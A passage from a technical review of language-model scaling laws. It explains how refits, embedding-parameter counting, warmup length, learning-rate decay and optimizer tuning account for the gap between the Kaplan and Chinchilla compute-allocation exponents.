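| Parameter term, A/N^α | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Data term, B/D^β | 0.221 | 0.142 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.967 | 1.921 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Both fits correctly predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, and they give nearly the same parameter term. They differ in how much loss more data could still remove. In the original fit, Chinchilla's data term is 0.142, which suggests that the model was still short of text after 1.4 trillion tokens. In the corrected fit, the term is only 0.075, and much of the difference has moved into E, the loss that no amount of training can remove.

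At the best split between parameters and tokens, α times the parameter term should equal β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the original fit gives 0.029 and 0.041, which implies that the model should have been smaller and trained on more tokens. Under the corrected fit, both values are 0.028 to three decimal places, so the model is already almost exactly balanced. For Chinchilla's compute, the optimum under the original law is about 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens (59 tokens per parameter), compared with about 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens (18 per parameter) under the corrected law.

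The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters also changes with the compute budget, in proportion to C^((α−β)/(α+β)). Under the original fit, it rises by 22 percent for every tenfold increase in compute. Under the corrected fit, it falls by about 6 percent, which is close to constant. This agrees with DeepMind's other two methods, which is further evidence that the correction is right. However, for budgets of 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found that anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter was consistent with their corrected fit.

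### How much depends on which runs the fit includes

The standard errors of the corrected exponents understate how uncertain they are. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five unusual runs back in, β rose from 0.366 to 0.452. B rose to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650, so the data hardly constrained it. They list the allocation exponent for this fit as 0.512, but the α and β listed beside it imply 0.567. They also give an optimal ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter, but the listed values imply about 6 at Chinchilla's compute budget.

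Czech and colleagues got similar exponents, α = 0.351 and β = 0.459, when they tested their own fitting software on the 217 recovered runs that used less than 10²¹ FLOPs. They minimized the squared error in the loss, which gives unusual runs more influence than the Huber function does. Switching to a Huber version of this objective lowered β to 0.408.

*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) questions the Chinchilla formula itself. It compares the formula with a neural network and kernel regression, neither of which assumes a particular equation. Over 20 random splits of the 245 runs, both methods predicted the held-out runs more accurately than the formula did. The paper's own estimates are a = 0.482 and γ = 0.16.

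| Fit | Runs | α | β | a | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | over 400 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.46 | 0.155 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 240 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.51 | 0.178 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, unusual runs included | 245 | 0.345 | 0.452 | 0.57 | 0.196 |
| Czech and colleagues, squared error | 217 | 0.351 | 0.459 | 0.57 | 0.199 |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 245 | none | none | 0.48 | 0.16 |

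There is a good case for leaving out the five runs, because nobody would train a large model on fewer than 0.5 tokens per parameter, and a formula that fits sensible runs well need not fit those. Still, a plausible range for γ from this one experiment is about 0.16 to 0.20, and the choice of runs and fitting method affects the estimate as much as the mistake that Besiroglu and colleagues corrected. Every estimate in the range is at least about three times Kaplan's 0.050.

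### Errors in the model sizes

The Chinchilla paper's values of N are also in doubt. The paper lists the sizes of 50 models along with their dimensions, such as the number of layers and their width. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes from these dimensions with a standard formula. All 50 recalculated sizes were smaller than the listed ones, by 3.6 to 15.2 percent and by 7.4 percent on average.

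The standard formula counts four matrices in each attention layer, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to one another. Counting five instead reproduced 44 of the 50 listed model sizes and reduced the largest gap between a calculated size and a listed one to 8.7 percent. The three candidate sets of sizes were then the listed sizes, those from the standard formula and those from the formula with five matrices.

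Schaeffer and colleagues used the rebuilt data and Besiroglu's code to fit the law with each set of model sizes. None of the five fitted values changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. For every tenfold increase in compute, the ratio fell by 1.2 with the listed sizes and by 0.6 with the standard ones. The ambiguity about model sizes therefore doesn't meaningfully change a or γ.

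If every model is really 10 percent smaller than its listed size, changing A in the fit compensates for the error, and α stays the same. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying all the sizes by constants between a thousandth and a thousand. The fitted α hardly changed, except with the two smallest constants, where the fit became unstable.

By contrast, adding a constant to every parameter count changes the slope of loss against size on logarithmic axes, which determines α. An extra 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest model, which has 42 million, but barely changes one with 15 billion. As the added constant went from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481, while β showed no trend. If β stays at 0.366, a falls from 0.65 to 0.43 and γ rises from 0.13 to 0.21.

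A bias in the recorded model sizes that grows with size also changes the fitted α. Schaeffer and colleagues stretched or compressed the range of sizes by raising each size's ratio to the average to a power s, and the fitted α changed in proportion to 1/s. Random errors in the sizes mostly widened the uncertainty in α.

They concluded that developers can keep relying on Chinchilla's prescriptions. That seems fair for the errors they found, which are close to proportional. But their other tests show that both exponents are sensitive to miscounting small models' parameters by a larger share than large models', which happens when embedding parameters are left out.

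### Bias in the parabola fits

The fixed-budget method has its own problem, because it fits parabolas to loss curves that are not true parabolas. Czech and colleagues showed this by calculating noise-free losses from the published Chinchilla law, which they treated as true, and testing whether the parabola method recovered the right answer.

The method recovered the exponents exactly, but the intercept of the power law for tokens was off by 4.1 percent when model sizes ranged from a sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. Extrapolating to 10²⁴ FLOPs gave 5.1 percent too few tokens. With sizes from half to twice the optimum, the error was only 0.3 percent.

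If α and β differ, the curve of loss against model size at a fixed compute budget is steeper on one side, and a symmetrical parabola fitted to it has its lowest point slightly to one side of the true minimum. Under the Chinchilla law, the curve has the same shape at every budget because the parameter and data terms both shrink as C^−γ. The parabola therefore misestimates the optimal model size by the same factor at every budget. A constant factor shifts a line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope, so the exponent a is unaffected.

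The fitted exponent, a, changes if the range of model sizes drifts away from the optimum as the budget grows. Researchers have to guess where the optimum lies before training, and their guesses may get worse at larger budgets. Czech and colleagues simulated ranges that were centred correctly at the smallest budget but were off by a factor of three at the largest. The error then varied with the budget, which changed the slope of the fitted line and therefore a. They saw signs of both drifting centres and asymmetric loss curves in published plots from Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

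To measure the practical effect, they applied the parabola method to the rebuilt Chinchilla data and extrapolated to 5.8 × 10²³ FLOPs. Compared with the split recommended by a parametric fit, the parabola method's split would waste 37.9 percent of the compute budget. The figure fell to 12.5 percent after they removed runs far from the centre of each valley and budgets where the valley was too flat to locate. Both percentages assume that the parametric fit is right, so they measure how far the two methods disagree and are not direct evidence of waste.

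The same comparison suggested that the parabola method had overestimated the optimal number of tokens for Llama 3 by about 60 percent. The estimated waste was only 6.5 percent of the budget, or about $1.4 million, because the loss changes slowly near its minimum. Czech and colleagues prefer fitting the whole formula, provided that the optimizer starts from many points. Neither method was biased on artificial data with ideal conditions, but even there the parabola method's estimates of the exponent had about eight times the variance of those from fitting the whole formula.

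None of this affects γ, because the parabola method finds the best model size at each budget without estimating α, β or E. Every Chinchilla loss exponent in the range from 0.155 to 0.199 therefore comes from fitting a surface to the losses.

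## How leaving out embedding parameters raises the allocation exponent

Schaeffer and colleagues changed the fitted exponents by adding a constant to every model size. Kaplan and colleagues had made a similar change in 2020 by leaving embeddings out of N. Pearce and Song worked out how this affects the allocation exponent, mostly from figures published in the Kaplan and Chinchilla studies. They assumed the Chinchilla law is true, rewrote it in Kaplan's units and calculated the exponent that Kaplan's method would then give. They got 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which fit of the law they used. With all parameters counted, the same two fits give 0.46 and 0.51.

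### How the embedding share shrinks

Each layer of a transformer has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so 4 layers of width 160 have about 1.23 million. The embedding tables have 160 parameters for every token in the vocabulary and every position in the context. With Kaplan's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context of 1,024 tokens, they have 8.2 million parameters, or 87 percent of the model's total.

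If the model becomes ten times as wide and ten times as deep, its layers grow a thousandfold, to 1.23 billion parameters, but its embedding tables grow only tenfold, to 82 million, which is 6 percent of the model. The model is then 1,000 times as large by Kaplan's count, which leaves out the embedding parameters, but only 139 times as large by Chinchilla's, which includes them.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let d be the width, l the number of layers and R the ratio d/l. From here on, N is the number of non-embedding parameters and N_T is the total. Then

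N = 12ld² = 12d³/R, so d = (RN/12)^(1/3).

If R is the same for every model, width grows as the cube root of N. The embedding tables have (v + h)d parameters, so they grow as the cube root of N too:

N_T = N + ωN^(1/3), where ω = (v + h)(R/12)^(1/3).

Here v is the vocabulary size and h is the number of positions with learned embeddings.

The fixed ratio is an assumption, because Kaplan and colleagues did not list the shapes of all their models. Pearce and Song checked it against DeepMind's list of model shapes by fitting a curve with the power also free to vary. The fitted power was 0.34, close to one third, and the fitted ω was 47,491, which corresponds to a width about 39 times the depth. DeepMind used a vocabulary of 32,000 and no learned position embeddings. For Kaplan's larger vocabulary and learned position embeddings, the formula gives an ω of about 77,000.

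### Why the result is no longer a power law

Kaplan's compute also leaves out embeddings, so C = 6ND with N as the non-embedding count. The number of training tokens, D, is the same under either count. In the Chinchilla law, only the parameter term therefore needs a new form:

L = E + A/(N + ωN^(1/3))^α + B(6N/C)^β.

Making N 1 percent larger no longer makes the whole model 1 percent larger. If e is the embedding share of all parameters, the total grows by s percent, where

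s = 1 − 2e/3.

In a model that is nearly all embeddings, s is one third. In a very large model, it is close to 1. The condition for the best split of a fixed budget, which previously balanced α times the parameter term against β times the data term, becomes

αs × (parameter term) = β × (data term).

Solving this for the compute at which a model of size N is optimal gives

C = 6N × (βB/αA)^(1/β) × N_T^(α/β) × s^(−1/β).

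If embeddings were negligible, N_T would equal N, s would be 1, and this would be a power law. But N_T and s do not follow powers of N, so the graph of N against C on logarithmic axes is a curve. It has a slope at each point, which Pearce and Song call the local exponent, g. Written in terms of the embedding share, their formula is

1/g = 1 + αs/β − 4e(1 − e)/(9βs).

For tiny models, e approaches 1 and the formula reduces to g = β/(α/3 + β). For very large models, e approaches 0 and the formula becomes the usual β/(α + β). These limits are 0.76 and 0.51 with the corrected fit (α = 0.348 and β = 0.366), and 0.72 and 0.46 with the original fit. ω affects the model size at which the exponent moves from one limit to the other, but not the limits themselves.

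| Non-embedding parameters | Embedding share of total | Local exponent, corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.76 |
| 100,000 | 96% | 0.83 |
| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 4.5% | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 1.0% | 0.52 |

The allocation exponent is high for tiny models because their total parameter count grows only as the cube root of N, the number of non-embedding parameters. The parameter term in the loss therefore falls slowly as N grows. A small increase in tokens is enough to keep the data term in balance with it, so most of the extra compute goes to N.

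Between the two limits, the exponent rises before it falls. It peaks at 0.98 when N is about 1.9 million, where the optimal number of training tokens hardly grows with compute. It is still 0.85 at 10 million, where embeddings make up half the model. In this range s rises from one third towards 1, so each extra percent of N adds more to the total than the last one did, which makes larger models look like an even better use of compute.

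Relabelling the models that are optimal under the full count with Kaplan's N and C would not produce this rise. The exponent would fall steadily from 0.76 to 0.51, with a value of 0.61 at the halfway point, compared with 0.85 in the calculation above. The results differ because Kaplan's budget excludes embedding compute, which changes which models are optimal.

### The simulation over Kaplan's range of sizes

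Kaplan and colleagues fitted one straight line through models of many sizes, so no single local exponent corresponds to their result. Pearce and Song therefore simulated the whole study. They used the rewritten law to generate training curves for 20 model sizes, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 790 non-embedding parameters to 1.58 billion. They found the model with the lowest loss at each level of compute and fitted a power law to those points. The exponent was 0.78 with the corrected fit and 0.74 with the original one.

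The match with 0.73 is impressive given that nothing was tuned to produce it, but it relies on extrapolating the Chinchilla law far below the model sizes DeepMind tested. Fourteen of the 20 simulated models are smaller than DeepMind's smallest.

The assumption of a fixed shape also fails for the smallest models. If width is 39 times depth, a model with 790 parameters would have about a third of a layer. Kaplan's smallest real model has 768 parameters, as many as a single layer of width 8, and Kaplan and colleagues excluded one-layer networks from their fits of loss against compute. Excluding them here makes little difference. A two-layer model of the assumed shape has about 150,000 non-embedding parameters, and the average slope of the curve from there to 1.58 billion is 0.73 with the corrected fit. Using the larger ω that suits Kaplan's vocabulary also has little effect, raising the average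 slope over the full range from 0.75 to 0.76.

The choice of model sizes matters much more. The average slope is only 0.62 for models with at least 10 million non-embedding parameters, so Kaplan and colleagues would have measured an exponent roughly midway between 0.73 and 0.51 if they had left out embeddings but trained only models in that range. With models of 10 billion parameters or more, leaving out embeddings would hardly have changed the exponent.

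Hoffmann and colleagues had also suspected that small models were part of the problem, but for a different reason. When they fitted separate lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their own lowest-loss points, the slopes differed, and the trend suggested that the best models at large budgets might be even smaller than they had predicted. Leaving out embeddings cannot explain the change in slope, because they had counted embeddings in both parameters and compute. The Chinchilla formula does not explain it either, because it makes the optimal size follow an exact power law, which has a constant slope.

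### Tests on trained models

Pearce and Song also trained five small models, with 0.8, 1.6, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 million total parameters, on a collection of books. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, the context was only 16 tokens, and each run used 262 or 524 million tokens. They chose the best of four learning rates for each model and kept it constant during training. Chinchilla's training-curve method gave an allocation exponent of 0.49 for these runs when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out embeddings.

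The runs were identical, so only the method of counting parameters can explain this difference. The experiment also helps with the extrapolation problem, since it suggests that an exponent near 0.5 holds for very small models when all parameters are counted. However, the models were extreme cases. With a vocabulary of 50,257, an embedding table of width 16 has 0.8 million parameters, so the smallest model was almost entirely embeddings. The total parameter counts span less than a factor of six, and Pearce and Song give no margin of error for the exponents. In their tests, changing the learning-rate schedule had a smaller effect than changing which parameters were counted.

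*On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a similar result for a wider range of models, using two-layer transformers with widths from 64 to 2,048, trained on web text with a context of 100 tokens. With embeddings included, the exponents for model size and data were nearly equal, with a ratio of 0.94. Without embeddings, they were 0.742 for model size and 0.386 for data. Kaplan's were 0.73 and 0.27, so only the model-size exponents are close. The exponents without embeddings add up to 1.13, but they should add up to 1 if compute is 6ND with the same N.

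*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law studies, refitted scaling laws to models that Porian and colleagues had trained and found that excluding embeddings changed the laws substantially. The predictions with and without embeddings moved further apart at larger scales, even though embeddings become negligible in large models. This happens because the lines were fitted to small models and have different slopes, so they keep separating when extended.

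*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compares six ways of counting parameters in models with 4 to 34 million parameters. It concludes that each gives a reasonable scaling law and that the choice matters little next to other factors, although Pearce and Song's formula predicts a large effect near these sizes. However, the size of the effect depends on the vocabulary, and the exponent can differ between counts even when each gives a law that fits well.

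### Counting parameters and counting compute

So far, leaving out embeddings has meant leaving them out of both N and C. These are separate choices because a language model uses token tables in two places. At the input, it looks up the row for each token, which takes almost no arithmetic. At the output, it multiplies its final internal vector by a matrix with one row per token to get a score for every possible next token. This output layer uses as much compute per parameter as any other matrix in the model.

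Many models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to produce output logits, a practice known as tying the weights. Kaplan and colleagues listed the output step as having no parameters of its own but requiring 2dv operations per token, then left those operations out of their compute formula. Porian and colleagues suggest that tied weights may be the reason. If the shared matrix counts as an embedding, removing embeddings from N also removes the output layer from 6ND, even though the hardware still performs that layer's operations.

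When the input and output embeddings share one matrix, counting it once gives nearly the right compute, so Pearce and Song's total parameter count fixes both problems. When the matrices are separate, the total also includes the input matrix, which uses almost no compute, so 6ND is more accurate if N excludes that matrix but includes the output matrix. Porian and colleagues used this definition. In their smallest model, with 3 layers of width 96, the output layer has 4.8 million of the 5.2 million parameters used in arithmetic, so ignoring it understates compute by 93.5 percent. In their largest, with 30 layers of width 1,504, the error is 8.4 percent. Including the output layer lowered the exponent by 0.13 to 0.17 in their reproduction of Kaplan's runs.

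By contrast, the detailed compute formula used by Hoffmann and colleagues counts a full matrix multiplication at the input as well as the output. They noted that these multiplications are a small share of the compute for large models.

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, trained spiking networks, whose units pass on only zeros and ones. The models had separate input and output embedding matrices, which together made up 15 to 67 percent of the parameters. They estimated the allocation exponent under three definitions of N using the same runs and compute budgets, which isolates the effect of how parameters are counted.

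| Parameters in N | Allocation exponent, parabola fits | Allocation exponent, parametric fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither token matrix | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Output matrix only | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Both matrices | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Redefining N without changing the compute budgets therefore moved the exponent across most of the gap between Kaplan and Chinchilla. The straight lines fitted the optimal sizes equally well under all three definitions, so a good fit is not evidence for one definition over another. Saunders and colleagues had only 19 runs at four budgets, none above 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The lowest estimate ranged from 0.53 to 0.62 when they dropped one budget at a time, so the individual exponents are less certain than the direction of the change.

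### Whether N should include embeddings

When Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of the count, models of different depths fell on a single curve. They inferred that developers could shrink the embedding matrix without hurting performance, and cited recent work that had done so.

Pearce and Song reply that embeddings do more than convert tokens into vectors of the right length. They cite studies that split word embeddings into interpretable components of meaning, found linear representations of space and time in language models, and improved arithmetic with better-designed embeddings. If embeddings store knowledge, they see no reason to exclude them from a model's size. They recommend that future studies report total parameters and total compute.

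Neither argument settles how to divide a compute budget, because that also depends on how much compute each part of the model uses. Even if the output matrix added nothing to a model's knowledge, every training token would still have to pass through it, and it would use most of a small model's compute. This is a stronger reason to include the output matrix than any argument about what embeddings represent, but it does not apply to a separate input table.

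Some evidence also favours Kaplan's count for predicting loss. *Predictable Scale* (2025) fitted a scaling law with and without embeddings. The two versions made similar predictions near the models used in the fit, but the version without embeddings extrapolated better to larger models. Porian and colleagues note that DeepSeek, which compared three definitions of model size, also got its best predictions of loss at large scale from one that ignores the output layer. These results weaken the case for always reporting total parameters, but not the explanation of Kaplan's exponent, which depends only on the two studies having counted parameters differently.

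Researchers can convert between parameter counts with and without embeddings. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses Pearce and Song's formula to correct scaling laws from 2020 that excluded embeddings. It generates points from the old laws, converts their model sizes and compute to totals that include embeddings, and fits new exponents and a new minimum loss.

### The exponent of 0.88

Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song reproduce Kaplan's corrected exponent of 0.73 but not the raw 0.88. Comparing the simulation with 0.73 is reasonable, because the Chinchilla law describes runs that did not share Kaplan's fixed batch size and long warmup. But the embedding count alone cannot explain the raw exponent. Pearce and Song say that other differences between the studies, such as position embeddings and training schedules, probably had smaller effects.

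## How warmup, learning-rate decay and optimizer tuning change the allocation exponent

The way embedding parameters are counted explains only part of the gap between the Kaplan and Chinchilla exponents. Much of the rest comes from training settings that suited large models far better than small ones. The badly matched learning-rate decay that Hoffmann and colleagues suggested as the cause in 2022 contributes the least.

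### The settings

Warmup is the initial rise in the learning rate. Developers use it because large updates to an untrained network can make training diverge. Decay is the fall that follows, and it took up the rest of each of Kaplan's runs.

The optimizer turns gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each parameter, into updates. Adam, which Kaplan's team used for most models, and its variant AdamW divide each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. They estimate that size from a running average of squared gradients. At each step, they multiply the old average by a setting called β₂ and add 1 − β₂ times the newest squared gradient, so a higher β₂ makes old gradients fade more slowly. The latest 14 steps carry half the weight when β₂ is 0.95, compared with the latest 69 at 0.99 and the latest 693 at 0.999.

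### The decay hypothesis

Kaplan's team used the loss early in a long run as the loss of a short run. A run planned for 131 billion tokens still has nearly its full learning rate after 5 billion, so its loss then is higher than that of a 5-billion-token run that has finished its decay. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that this made short training look worse than it is and contributed to the conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

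At any single budget, a penalty on short runs favours a smaller model that trains for longer, which is the opposite of Kaplan's advice. The penalty raises the allocation exponent only if it is heavier at small budgets than at large ones, so that it lowers the best model size at small budgets and has little effect on it at large ones.

Hoffmann's team tried cosine decay schedules between 1 and 5 times as long as the run, at two run lengths, but measured only their effect on the final loss. They did not refit the exponent with mismatched schedules, so the experiment does not show whether the mismatch changes it. Porian and colleagues add that "learning rate schedule" could also cover warmup, but Hoffmann's experiment varied only the decay, and later papers took the hypothesis to be about decay.

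Kaplan and colleagues had also tested schedules, on a model with 3 million parameters. They concluded that the choice of schedule was mostly irrelevant if the learning rate, summed over the run, was large enough and the schedule included a warmup and a final decay. The losses used to fit the allocation exponent don't meet those conditions. They were measured long before the final decay, and for the smallest budgets the summed learning rate was tiny.

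### Correcting one setting at a time

Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it in stages, using over 900 training runs and 16 model sizes from 5 million to 901 million parameters. They trained on OpenWebText2, which has about 30 billion tokens and resembles Kaplan's data, and on RefinedWeb, which has about 600 billion tokens and resembles the web pages that made up roughly half of Chinchilla's data. They found the best model size at each of 12 compute budgets, from 1.25 × 10¹⁶ to 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and fitted a power law to the results.

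| Setup | a, RefinedWeb | a, OpenWebText2 | Optimal tokens per parameter, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup reproduced | 0.835 | 0.864 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Output-layer compute counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorter warmup | 0.602 | 0.603 | 7 to 50 |
| Matched cosine decay | 0.571 | 0.574 | 10 to 39 |
| Tuned optimizer settings, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 14 to 16 |

Each row of the table adds a correction to the row above, except that the last row goes back to a constant learning rate after warmup. Tuning therefore lowers the exponent from 0.602 to 0.497, not from 0.571. On RefinedWeb, counting the output layer lowers the exponent by 0.129, shortening the warmup lowers it by 0.104, and tuning lowers it by 0.105, so no single correction accounts for most of the change.

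Kaplan's team could not have detected the problem from the quality of the fits, because the straight line explained 99.9 percent of the variation in the reproduced setup and 99.7 percent in the fully corrected one.

Nobody outside OpenAI can apply these corrections to the original runs, because Kaplan's raw data is not public. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 238 of Porian's measurements instead. Porian's models are similar to Kaplan's but have a newer design, a context twice as long, and separate input and output token matrices. Still, on the dataset most like Kaplan's, the 95 percent interval for the reproduced exponent runs from 0.82 to 0.90, which includes 0.88.

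Counting the output layer, like counting embeddings, lowers the exponent because it adds proportionally more to small models than to large ones.

### Why a long warmup steepens the line

Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or 1.57 billion tokens. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model for Porian's smallest budget has about 10 million parameters and trains on about 200 million tokens. Under Kaplan's schedule, that run would end 13 percent of the way through the warmup, and its average learning rate would be 6.5 percent of the peak. The best model for the largest budget has about 460 million parameters and trains on 9.2 billion tokens. Under the same schedule, its average learning rate would be about 91 percent of the peak.

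The long warmup therefore penalises short runs, which small models should have. With a small budget, an even smaller model does better because it gets through more tokens for the same compute and reaches the part of the schedule where it can learn at a reasonable speed. Large budgets don't benefit from this change, so the best model size falls only at small budgets, and the line of best model size against compute becomes steeper.

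The same effect explains why the optimal amount of data seemed to grow so slowly. Even models trained on small budgets needed enough tokens to get through the warmup, so as budgets grew, most of the extra compute could go to larger models. Porian and colleagues point out that Kaplan's plot shows the same pattern, where the optimal number of steps is near or below 3,000 at many budgets.

Across Porian's budgets, which span a factor of 2,048, changing the exponent by 0.104 requires distorting the best model size at one end by a factor of only 2.2. The warmup took 1.2 percent of Kaplan's 250,000 steps, which is not unusually long for a complete run, and it was too long only for runs that should have stopped early.

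Porian's team instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. They checked this rule on a model with 108 million parameters and 2.1 billion training tokens. Warmups of one, two and four times the parameter count gave losses between 3.528 and 3.536 nats. A warmup of 16 times the parameter count raised the loss to 3.586 nats. That warmup lasted 1.7 billion tokens, which is close to Kaplan's fixed length.

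The best warmup length also seems to depend on the peak learning rate. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) varied the two together. The best warmup was short and hardly changed with run length at low peak rates, but often grew with run length at high ones. The best runs, for models of 60 to 350 million parameters, used 23 to 39 percent of their 128,000 steps for warmup. Their explanation is that a longer warmup slows learning in directions where the loss surface curves gently, but removes error in steep directions that a high constant rate corrects only slowly.

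Topollai and Choromanska also found that the warmup rule can change which learning rate looks best, which supports Porian's view that warmup distorts comparisons between runs. But their results cast some doubt on Porian's own rule, which sets warmup at 5 percent of the run at 20 tokens per parameter. That may be too short for high learning rates. How much a better rule would change the allocation exponent is unknown.

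### Why decay lowers the loss but not the exponent

To test Hoffmann's hypothesis, Porian and colleagues trained separate models for every compute budget, each with a cosine schedule that lowered the learning rate to 1 percent of its peak by the end of the budget. The exponent fell only from 0.602 to 0.571. Tuning the optimizer then brought it to 0.497 without any learning-rate decay, so matching the decay to the budget is neither sufficient nor necessary for Chinchilla's result.

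In Porian's experiments, the compute-optimal runs at every budget had a practically constant learning rate after warmup. None lasted longer than 10 billion tokens, and by that point a 131-billion-token cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5 percent. If decay lowers the loss of every model at a given budget by a similar amount, the U-shaped curve of loss against model size moves down, but its lowest point stays at the same model size.

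Learning-rate decay does lower the loss. The 108-million-parameter model reached 3.44 nats with decay and 3.53 without it, even though only the run without decay had tuned settings. The benefit also grew with compute. Developers therefore have good reason to use decay when they train a final model, but can leave it out when they only want to measure the allocation exponent. Leaving it out roughly halved the compute used in each of Porian's experiments, from 2.99 × 10²⁰ to 1.54 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, because a single run with a constant learning rate gives losses for many compute budgets.

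*Small-Scale Experiments* reports a similar split for predictions of loss. The scaling law was already recognisable when fitted to models with 4 to 34 million parameters trained without learning-rate decay, but adding decay cut the squared error of predictions for a larger test model by 98 percent.

### Batch size, learning rate and β₂

With 524,288 tokens per batch, a run of 200 million tokens has fewer than 400 updates, which is probably too few. Kaplan's team corrected for this afterwards with their formula for the critical batch size. Porian and colleagues instead looked for better settings and retrained the models.

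They ran 642 trials on six models with 5 to 221 million parameters, varying the batch size, learning rate and β₂, and fitted power laws for the best batch size and learning rate at each model size. In the earlier stages, every model had used Kaplan's batch size and a learning rate of 0.003. The tuned settings were a batch size of 41,000 tokens and a learning rate of 0.013 for the smallest model, and 1.3 million tokens and 0.0024 for the largest. A 10-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens now received about 3,100 updates, eight times as many as before.

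Oversized batches raise the allocation exponent in much the same way as a long warmup. At small compute budgets, they leave too few updates, which favors a smaller model trained on more tokens. This advantage disappears at large budgets. With tuned settings, the exponent on RefinedWeb was 0.497, and the predicted model size for Chinchilla's budget was within 15 percent of Chinchilla's actual size.

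Kaplan and colleagues had tuned their learning rates, but they acknowledged that shorter runs might tolerate higher ones, which they had not tried.

β₂ nearly spoiled the tuning. Porian's team first kept it at 0.95, and small batches performed poorly. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of each squared gradient, so the optimizer has to average over more steps to get a reliable value. Raising β₂ to 0.99 or 0.999 fixed this. With 0.95 alone, the best batch size stopped shrinking for the smallest models, which broke the trend the team needed for its power laws.

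*Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) supports this finding and offers a general rule of keeping the half-life of the average constant in tokens instead of steps. In tests on a model with 30 million parameters, the rule worked well across batch sizes without further tuning. If 0.95 suits batches of 524,288 tokens, the rule gives about 0.996 for Porian's smallest model. Porian's team used 0.99, which is higher than 0.95 but perhaps still too low.

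### How secure the tuned exponent is

Porian and colleagues tuned every model at 20 tokens per parameter, which is Chinchilla's own ratio, so their settings might favour runs near that ratio and bias the result towards Chinchilla's exponent. To check, they used losses from earlier in the tuning runs to estimate how each model would have done with ideal settings at other ratios. The exponent moved by less than 0.032, further away from Kaplan's. The settings also gave an exponent of 0.518 on OpenWebText2, although the team had tuned them only on RefinedWeb.

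*(Mis)Fitting* makes a different criticism, that each of Porian's laws depends on only 16 training runs and on losses interpolated between checkpoints. This is fair for the experiments in which one run per model supplied the losses for every budget, but it applies less to the matched-decay experiment, which had six or seven separate runs at each of the 12 budgets.

*Small-Scale Experiments* gives independent evidence that tuning matters most for small models. In a random search, 7.9 percent of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss for a model with 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent for one with 134 million. Trying 4 or 16 settings per model size was not enough to fit a reliable scaling law. The fit was imprecise with 64 settings and accurate with 256. Porian's search averaged 107 trials per size, which falls between those two numbers.

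All the errors that Porian's team corrected shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a negligible share of compute, a fixed warmup becomes a small part of the run, and the loss depends less on exact optimizer settings. Kaplan's team would probably have found an exponent closer to 0.5 if it had applied the same procedure only to much larger models.

### Why Pearce and Song needed fewer corrections

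Pearce and Song also tested training settings on their five small models, counting all parameters throughout.

| Learning rate | Decay | Runs per model | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 for every model | none | 1 | 0.58 |
| best for each model | none | 1 | 0.49 |
| best for each model | one cosine curve | 1 | 0.46 |
| best for each model | a cosine curve for each run length | 6 | 0.49 |

According to Hoffmann's hypothesis, giving each run length its own decay curve should lower the exponent. Here it rose from 0.46 to 0.49, though with only five tiny models the difference may be noise. Tuning the learning rate for each model had the largest effect, lowering the exponent by 0.09, which agrees with Porian's results.

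Pearce and Song treated training settings as secondary because none of the changes they tested mattered as much as how parameters were counted. But they did not vary warmup length or batch size, the settings that cause the most trouble in Kaplan's small runs. They used batches of 65,536 tokens, an eighth of Kaplan's, and trained every model for at least 4,000 updates.

The two papers also try to explain different exponents. Porian's team started from the raw 0.88, while Pearce and Song started from 0.73, after Kaplan's batch-size correction had already removed part of the gap.

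Porian and colleagues confirmed this by keeping their tuned settings but restoring the long warmup and again leaving the output layer out of the compute count. The exponent was 0.717, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Kaplan's formula evidently corrected for oversized batches about as well as retraining the models did. Porian and colleagues also note that Henighan and colleagues got exponents near 0.73 for several kinds of data when they tuned their small models but kept the long warmup and the old compute count.

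The papers still disagree about what caused the drop from 0.73 to 0.50. Pearce and Song attribute most of it to parameter counting, while Porian's team attributes it to counting and warmup together. Over the range of model sizes Porian's team trained, Pearce and Song's formula gives an average exponent of roughly 0.75 from the counting error alone. That is higher than the 0.717 Porian's team measured with both errors present, so the formula probably overstates the effect of counting. Pearce and Song accept that they slightly overestimated Kaplan's exponent, and suggest that Kaplan's use of a single decay curve may be the reason. An experiment with tuned settings, a short warmup and no output layer in the count would separate the two effects, but Porian's team does not list one among its results.

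### Whether better data favours larger models

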